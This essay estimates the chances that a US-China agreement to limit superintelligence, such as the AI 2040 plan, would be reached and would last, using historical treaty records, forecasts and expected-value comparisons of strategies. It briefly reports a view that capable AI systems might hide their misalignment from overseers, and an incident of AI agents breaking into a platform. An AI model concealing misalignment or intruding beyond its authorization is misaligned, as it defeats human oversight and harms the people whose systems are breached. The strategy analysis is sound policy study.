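Disease eradication resembles a ban on superintelligence in that a few exceptions can undo the whole effort. But no government stood to gain from keeping smallpox, so eradication's 14% success rate may be too high for AI. That rate is also very imprecise because it is based on only seven cases. Global goals don't narrow the estimate much, since their success rates range from zero for the Aichi targets to 64% on Jolly's generous grading.

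Constitutions provide by far the most cases, but they are not agreements between rivals. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted about 31 years, and START and New START lasted about 15 each. The United States left the Iran deal, which rested on a president's signature, within three years. So 69% may be too low for an agreement that both countries ratify and too high for one they don't. But these four cases are famous, and the count leaves out treaties that never took effect.

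### Why AI plans might do better

An AI agreement needs fewer governments at the start than most global plans do. The yaws campaign depended on 46 countries, while American and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier AI. Treaties among small groups of countries also did better in Hoffman and Poirier's review, though the review left out treaties between only two countries.

Chips also give governments something physical to control. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and that the machines they need for the most advanced ones come from a single Dutch company. Astral Codex Ten says every important chip company is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The newsletter writer Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan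 and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain for security guarantees and exemptions. Friedman is probably right that these countries would want something in return for cooperating, since even the Montreal Protocol needed a trade ban and a fund to bring in nearly every country.

The arms limits that rivals kept were mostly on weapons they could monitor from outside, which is fairly good historical support for relying on visible hardware. But after the naval powers limited battleships in a 1922 treaty, they began competing in cruisers, whose numbers it did not restrict. An agreement on chips could similarly push developers toward methods that need fewer of them.

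The shorter horizon should help too. With the half-life estimated for constitutions, an institution is more than four times as likely to last ten years as fifty. But ten years of rapid AI progress may strain an agreement more than ten ordinary years would. Astral Codex Ten points out that if AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one after a decade. The AI 2040 plan would have both countries limit their growth to prevent this. No past arms treaty has had to survive such a fast shift in power, which is a reason to put an agreement's chance of lasting ten years below 69%.

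MIRI's researchers also expect a shared threat to unite rivals. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven military coalitions of former or current rivals, from the Greek cities that fought Persia in 481 BC to the countries that fought the Islamic State from 2014. Britain and France fought Russia together in the Crimea 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Governments that feared superintelligence as much as these allies feared their enemies might also accept heavy costs, as the United States did in the Second World War, which at its peak cost more than 40% of the country's annual GDP.

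These cases show that such alliances are possible, but not how often a shared threat produces one, because the list omits rivals who failed to unite. In August 1939, for example, Britain and France could not agree on an alliance with the Soviet Union, which signed a pact with Germany instead. The coalitions were also short, lasting between two and ten years by MIRI's dates, with a median of four, and only the Chinese one reached ten. MIRI acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and that critics could reasonably say the threat from AI isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. It expects the threat to become clearer with time. But if AI then seemed safe for a few years, support for the agreement could fade, as it did for the yaws campaign when few cases remained.

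Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2040 plan to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours (summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, planning together as the two countries' military staffs did. He also mentioned that the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project at the time. The alliance defeated Germany, but about a year later the two governments failed to agree on how to control the bomb.

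Cold War arms control is a better precedent, because the danger came partly from the race itself. According to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*, leaders on both sides recognized that unlimited competition would probably be economically devastating and make unintended escalation more likely. But the first agreements limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and a delay that long would be too long for a strategy that depends on acting within a narrow window.

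### Why they might do worse

Cheating on an AI agreement could pay far more than cheating on an arms treaty. A country that launched a nuclear attack could expect retaliation, while a country that built superintelligence first might expect to win before anyone could respond. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the deal was worth 10. If having the new weapons is worth 60 to the cheater instead of 30, an attempt to cheat is worth

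0.2 × 60 − 1 = 11

That is more than the deal is worth, so even certain detection would not deter it. But leaders who believe that nobody could control a superintelligence would expect to gain little from building one. Kokotajlo makes a related point to Rodriguez and Cox: a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but its AI might. The stability of an agreement therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI.

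Even leaders who agree about the danger may not agree on terms. The AI 2040 plan would make research public, which would let Chinese companies catch up. Friedman argues that this would make the plan unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The Baruch Plan failed partly for a similar reason. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI development stable.

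In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, the supporter of a pause argues that China has the stronger incentive to agree because it is losing the race. A critic of the AI Futures Project doubted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity and industrial robots, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but it also means that the leading country will usually be the reluctant one, whereas START was an agreement between rough equals.

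The evidence of danger is harder to interpret than it was for nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether an AI system was about to become dangerous. The same critic thinks this undermines the plan's *mutually assured compute destruction*, under which either country could destroy the data centers built during the agreement. A government might use that power for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI. Friedman adds that a false alarm could push both sides to act first. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo defended the idea as safer than leaving the countries to fire missiles at each other's data centers. He estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast, so a race that resumed after several years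 of construction would be much more dangerous than one today.

Leaders are starting to take the danger of AI more seriously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival, although it did not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. Even a consensus on the danger might not be enough, since governments broadly accept climate science but their policies still fall far short of their climate goals.

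Nobody can rehearse the arrival of superintelligence, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that very capable AI systems might realize they were misaligned and hide it until it was too late to correct them. This puts AI plans at a serious disadvantage, because the successful plans compared earlier all had fast feedback.

Governments could at least rehearse parts of the agreement. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Inspectors need equipment that doesn't exist yet. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself judges that core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule, although the scenario has verification working worldwide within about three years. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets having nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China, and that serious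 domestic regulation should probably come first. Regulating domestically first would also let a government find out which rules work before a treaty depends on them.

Rapid technical change may be the largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. At the recent rate, the computing power needed for a given level of AI would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less computing power seem to have been rare, and that there is no obvious reason the plan would make them more common. This is a fair answer to the fear of a sudden jump, but it doesn't address steady improvement, which could also defeat chip controls.

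Because the technology would keep changing, the two governments would have to keep deciding what to allow. The critic of the AI Futures Project complained that the plan has no procedure for this. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about a new training method, their presidents threaten and yell at each other until they compromise. Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than a race. The records of treaties and constitutions suggest that, for a fast-moving technology, a procedure for changing the rules is probably worth more than one for complaining about violations.

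### An illustrative estimate

The following estimate puts a number on each step. Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | 20% | A guess, to compare with published forecasts |
| Verification works | 70% | A guess; some inspections have worked well, but nobody has a rate |
| Agreement holds for ten years | 69% | The record of constitutions, a large but distant class |
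| Research succeeds in time | 50% | Mostly a guess, with weak support from old technology forecasts |
| Restrictions lifted safely | 80% | A guess |

Multiplying the chances gives

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.69 × 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. Only the ten-year survival figure comes from a large set of historical cases, so the result is mostly a product of guesses.

The table can be checked against a figure from AI 2040. According to Friedman, AI 2040 estimates a 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which leaves a 52% chance that it would hold. In the table, the chance that verification works and the agreement also holds is 0.70 × 0.69, or 48%. If AI 2040's estimate already includes failures of verification, the 52% replaces that whole product and hardly changes the table's overall result. If it doesn't, the 52% should replace only the 69%, and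 the overall result falls to about 3%. AI 2040 also says, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

The steps may also share causes. A frightening accident or a long improvement in relations could lead to an agreement and then make both governments more willing to accept inspections, fund research and keep their promises. If such conditions raised every later step to 90%, the result would be

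0.20 × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. This is probably too generous, because political will can pay for research but can't guarantee a discovery. Leaving research at 50% and raising only the other three steps to 90% gives about 7%.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether the conditions that help an agreement get signed also help it get carried out. The end of the Cold War helped the two sides both sign START and carry it out. By contrast, the conditions behind the Iran deal included a particular American president, and the United States withdrew from the deal 16 months after he left office.

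Other reasonable inputs would give very different answers. A 5% chance of agreement, with the other steps as in the table, gives about 1%. A 40% chance of agreement and a 90% chance for each later step gives 26%.

The estimate covers one attempt at the whole plan, so it is not the chance that AI turns out well. If people fail to reach an agreement, they could still be lucky or reach one later. A broken agreement can also be useful. North Korea violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it did not test a nuclear weapon until 21 years after joining.

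### Published probabilities

AI 2040 gives its own odds and doesn't expect governments to follow its recommendation. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, has public forecasts on a recent question about limits on frontier AI and on older questions about any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, including Metaculus (2024). Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a play-money market with very little trading, so its figure deserves the least weight.

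| Source | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2040 authors, in Hamamoto | AI 2040 plan happens | 3–15% |
| AI 2040 authors, in Rodriguez and Cox | AI 2040 plan or something like it | 5–20% |
| Kokotajlo, in Lawfare, August 2026 | AI 2040 plan happens | 18% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | US-China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | US and China in a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
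| Metaculus, July 2025 | US and China sign such a treaty | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Manifold | International moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | 23% |

The numbers differ partly because they refer to different events. A treaty that only monitors AI development would count for the older Metaculus questions but would be far too weak for the AI 2040 plan or MIRI's agreement. The 9% forecast is for an event closer to what those plans need, though its deadline is slightly earlier than the AI 2040 plan's. Using 9% instead of 20% lowers the worked estimate from 4% to less than 2%.

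Several events since that forecast may have raised the odds. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate of the chance of the AI 2040 plan from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%, according to the host of the Lawfare podcast. By September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After they met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short account gave little more detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

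An announcement like this is far from a verified limit on AI. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. Most past nuclear arms control arrangements were legally binding treaties between two countries, and that system was already in an "unprecedented state of crisis" before New START expired, according to Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025). The worked estimate's 20% therefore looks somewhat high for an agreement strict enough to work, at least by 2029.

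The authors are much more hopeful about the results if governments did attempt the AI 2040 plan. Eli Lifland, one of them, gives it a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and a 42% chance of leading to a great future, according to Hamamoto. Lifland puts the same chances at 25% and 10% for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%.

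In the worked estimate, the later steps have only a 19% chance of all succeeding once governments reach an agreement. This is well below Lifland's 42% and 72%, mainly because the estimate requires the plan to work as designed, while Lifland's figures can include good outcomes after the agreement breaks down. Multiplying the authors' 3–15% chance that the plan happens by Lifland's 42% gives about 1–6%. The worked estimate of 4% falls inside that range, but this is weak confirmation because both calculations rest mostly on judgment and measure different kinds of success.

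## What low odds imply for choosing a strategy

A strategy with a 4% or 13% chance of working may still be the best use of someone's effort. That depends on how much the effort changes the odds, how valuable success would be, how bad failure would be, and what else the same people and money could do.

### Comparing a long shot with a safer bet

Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of an AI treaty by one percentage point, and the treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 points, say from 40% to 20%. On average the campaign removes

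0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points of risk

For the same money, the campaigners could press AI companies to adopt a safety measure. They have a 60% chance of succeeding, and the measure would remove half a point:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points of risk

The company measure is the better choice here. If the treaty removed 40 points instead, the treaty campaign would be worth 0.4 and would be the better choice. The two are equal if the treaty removes 30 points.

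The treaty's overall chance doesn't appear in this calculation, since going from 4% to 5% is worth as much as going from 50% to 51%. But an extra point is usually harder to gain when the chance is low. Suppose a campaign multiplies a treaty's odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 1.2. This adds about 4.5 points if the chance starts at 50%, but less than 0.8 if it starts at 4%. The reason the chance is low also matters a lot. A modest effort may achieve a lot if few people have tried, but even a large one may achieve little if rivals' interests conflict, as they did over the Baruch Plan.

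The value of success depends on how dangerous AI would be without the treaty. If that risk is 10%, a treaty can't reduce it by 20 percentage points. Lifland's estimates imply that the AI 2040 plan would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 47 points compared with a race at nearly full speed, which would favor the treaty campaign. The gain would be smaller if the alternative to a treaty were a more cautious race.

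Failure can also do harm. If the campaign has a 2% chance of producing a bad agreement that adds 10 points of risk, the expected harm is 0.2 points. That cancels the expected benefit of campaigning for a 20-point treaty. It also reduces the expected benefit of campaigning for a 40-point treaty from 0.4 points to 0.2, which is less than that of the company measure.

Nobody can measure whether a campaign raised a treaty's chance by one percentage point or a tenth of one, yet the campaign's expected value differs tenfold between the two. Wiblin's argument that rare large wins can make up for many failures is similarly hard to test, because a long run of failures is only weak evidence against it.

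### Having a plan ready for a crisis

The AI Futures Project published its plan partly for a time when leaders are frightened enough to want one. Astral Codex Ten connects this idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. If there is a 30% chance of such a crisis, and a prepared plan would then raise the chance of a good agreement by five percentage points, preparing it raises the overall chance by 1.5 percentage points, even if the plan has no effect otherwise.

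The Baruch Plan partly supports Friedman's view. The shock of the first atomic bombs got it a serious hearing, but not Soviet agreement.

Kokotajlo prepares plans through *scenario scrutiny*, which means writing out year by year what carrying out a plan would involve. He told Lawfare that many plans fail this test, and that people who expect to "muddle through" should also describe what that would look like. In *Plan A*, a post on further work, Larsen (2026) argues that other proposals are more likely to contain hidden contradictions because nobody has worked through them in as much detail. Larsen wants people to write competing scenarios.

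Kokotajlo also hopes for war games in which somebody tries to make the plan fail. His example is Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the player commanding the American fleet attacked from the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans would not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

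Scenario scrutiny can find flaws in a plan, but it is a poor way to estimate the plan's chances of success because it encourages the planning fallacy. The AI 2040 scenario also assumes that the American government will make wise decisions, so it doesn't test one of the most likely causes of failure, though a war game could.

The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that this kind of preparation "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. Popper and Lindblom made similar complaints about grand plans. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the exact opposite is true. According to Astral Codex Ten, the recommended pace would be faster or slower if circumstances in the 2030s called for it.

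### Matching plans to political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much political will they need.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little, with limited computing power |
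| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Greenblatt advises putting most effort into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

For example, suppose the world has a 5% chance of ending up in Plan A and a 40% chance of ending up in Plan D. Research that helped only under Plan A could remove at most the 7 points of risk remaining under that plan, so it would lower expected risk by at most 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 points. Research that removed just one point of risk under Plan D would lower expected risk by 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 points.

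The calculation changes for work that increases political will. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce risk by 0.68 percentage points, if the plans themselves account for the whole difference in risk. So advising most people to prepare for Plans C and D is consistent with promoting Plan A. Greenblatt, one of AI 2040's six authors, has done both.

Plan C isn't easy either. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders would accept very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Anthropic's six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice of the same kind.

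### A playbook of separate measures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, preferred a "playbook" to a plan. He thought people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail unless they reach several difficult goals, but that the world had a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover without one. He looked for measures that would each help a little if they partly succeeded and a lot if they fully succeeded, whatever happened to the others. The four he chose were alignment research, standards and monitoring for dangerous AI, a successful but careful AI company, and better protection against the theft of models.

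Separate measures don't all have to succeed, so they avoid the multiplication of odds that makes long plans fragile. Five independent measures, each with a 60% chance of removing half a percentage point of risk, remove 1.5 points on average, and the chance that at least one works is 99%. A plan that needs five steps, each with a 60% chance, succeeds less than 8% of the time, so it would have to remove about 19 points when it succeeds to reduce risk as much on average.

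The playbook is much less attractive to someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain by default, because five small improvements may then change nothing. Since 2023, companies have published the safety standards Karnofsky hoped for but have often made them loose. A careful company can also intensify the race it hopes to make safer. Karnofsky considered such a company the riskiest of the four measures, and he has a personal stake in it because he is married to Anthropic's president.

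### Plans with more than one route

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends keeping plans but adding alternatives. It examines Google's April 2025 safety plan and lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. For example, AI must improve without large unexpected jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities, and Google must devote enough computing power to alignment even when other uses could earn more. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be 43%.

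One of the eight, Google's, already has some breadth. Google intends to use AI to help align later AI, which could work if the helper is aligned, if people can easily spot its misbehavior, or if people can supervise it well enough that its alignment doesn't matter. If each condition independently had a 60% chance of holding, there would be a 94% chance that at least one held. According to the post, breadth matters most at the start of a plan, where the alternatives cover the widest range of futures.

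Alternatives help much less if the same event would defeat them all. One reader pointed out that if an AI became vastly superhuman within hours and without warning, no set of plans would help, though the reader thought such a jump unlikely.

Counting a strategy's conditions can also mislead. The post favors an analysis by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who recommend building the ability to halt AI development worldwide and then using it. That strategy apparently depends on the fewest conditions, but one of them is agreement between rival governments. A strategy with one condition that has a 20% chance of being met is less likely to succeed than one with eight conditions that each have a 90% chance. The post acknowledges in a footnote that the combined probability is what matters.

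### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favor a broad range of defenses and call resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by repairing vulnerable software quickly or screening orders for dangerous DNA. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or restricting access to them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise distinguishes adaptation, which reduces the damage a given AI ability causes, from the many approaches that try to change what AI systems can do and who can use them.

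This strategy avoids several problems that made past plans fail. A country benefits from protecting its own hospitals and power grid even if no other country does, and it can see fairly quickly whether the defenses work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that many of these measures don't require governments to restrict what companies release. It also acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

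How much resilience can achieve depends on how fast AI changes the world. Kapoor and colleagues think people and organizations will determine that speed, which would give defenders time to adapt. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. Kokotajlo's median forecast, by contrast, is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If superintelligence followed within months, defenses designed for human attackers might fail, but until then they would still limit the damage from weaker systems and ordinary criminals.

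### What failed plans can cost

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that an agreement that collapses can leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Under the AI 2040 plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments held back the software that could exploit it. Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

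He calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, the jump to superintelligence would happen 25 times faster than it would have without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the jump would be about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year might take less than a day. He assumes that ten times the computing power makes the process five times as fast. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup in 2033 would be only about tenfold.

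Davidson doubts that leaders would use the plan's safeguard, the power to destroy each other's new data centers. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Enforcing the deal would also mean destroying the factories and robots that could quickly replace the data centers, which would wreck most of both economies. The safeguard works only if a country is willing to strike even though it would suffer great damage itself, unlike nuclear deterrence, which works by persuading each side not to strike.

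Whether low odds of success make an agreement a bad bet depends on the risk without it. The following example uses AI 2040's estimate of a 52% chance that the agreement holds for ten years. The other numbers are invented.

| Risk of catastrophe | If AI is fairly safe by default | If AI is very dangerous by default |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 70% |
| Agreement holds | 5% | 15% |
| Agreement collapses | 30% | 80% |
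| Average with an agreement | 17% | 46% |

The same agreement makes things worse in one column and much better in the other. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger and puts more weight on how much people know about aligning AI. If researchers used the years of the agreement well, even a fast race afterward might be safer than a slow one today. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall.

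Another danger is that a weak AI treaty could stop only the careful developers, much as the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo argues that this matters less than it seems, because Chinese progress largely builds on American research and would slow if that research did. His argument is plausible while China is behind, but less so as it catches up.

Protecting against one kind of failure can make another worse. Plans to control AI also concentrate power, and a government that licenses models and tracks chips might keep those powers after the treaty that justified them ends. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that an American government worried about superintelligence would simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. Kokotajlo proposes countering concentrated power by publishing AI research and letting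 companies in many countries catch up. But this would leave China better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed, which Davidson fears could lead to a global dictatorship.

Even a plan that does no other harm may delay medicines and economic growth. Astral Codex Ten says holding back technology has historically been "one of the worst possible bets", and adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might remove, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If those dangers carried a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, an eleven-year delay would add about 2 percentage points to the risk. That is much smaller than the 20 or 40 points in the treaty example, but several times larger than the benefit of the company measure.

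### When strategies help or hinder one another

Some work is useful under almost any strategy. Rodriguez and Cox list chip tracking, whistleblower protections, equipment for monitoring data centers, and more AI expertise in government. All of these would help enforce a treaty, and most would also help a single government regulate its own companies. Protecting models from theft helps a leading company stay ahead, and it would also make secret projects harder to run under an agreement.

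Other strategies conflict with each other. One option in the AI 2040 scenario is for the United States to slow China down through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes, but this would make a later agreement harder to reach. A company that hopes to use its lead to work on safety needs to keep its methods secret, but the AI 2040 plan calls for publishing them.

Advocacy can have side effects as well. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the researcher Richard Ngo thinks the AI 2040 scenario's frequent discussion of a race with China reinforces the idea of one, and Kokotajlo thought Ngo might be right. If the company measure in the earlier example reassured politicians enough to lower the chance of a treaty by one point, the measure's value would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 when the treaty is worth 20. When the treaty is worth 40, the measure would do more harm than good. If it instead gave inspectors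 practice and raised the chance of a treaty by half a point, its value would rise to 0.4 when the treaty is worth 20 and 0.5 when it is worth 40.

When nobody knows which strategy is best, it makes sense to start with steps that leave the others open. For the AI 2040 plan, Davidson suggests that governments first ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. The drawbacks are that software advances leak more easily to secret projects and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to read. But governments could lift the ban later if they changed their minds, while reversing a decision to build would require persuading people to destroy enormously valuable data centers and factories.
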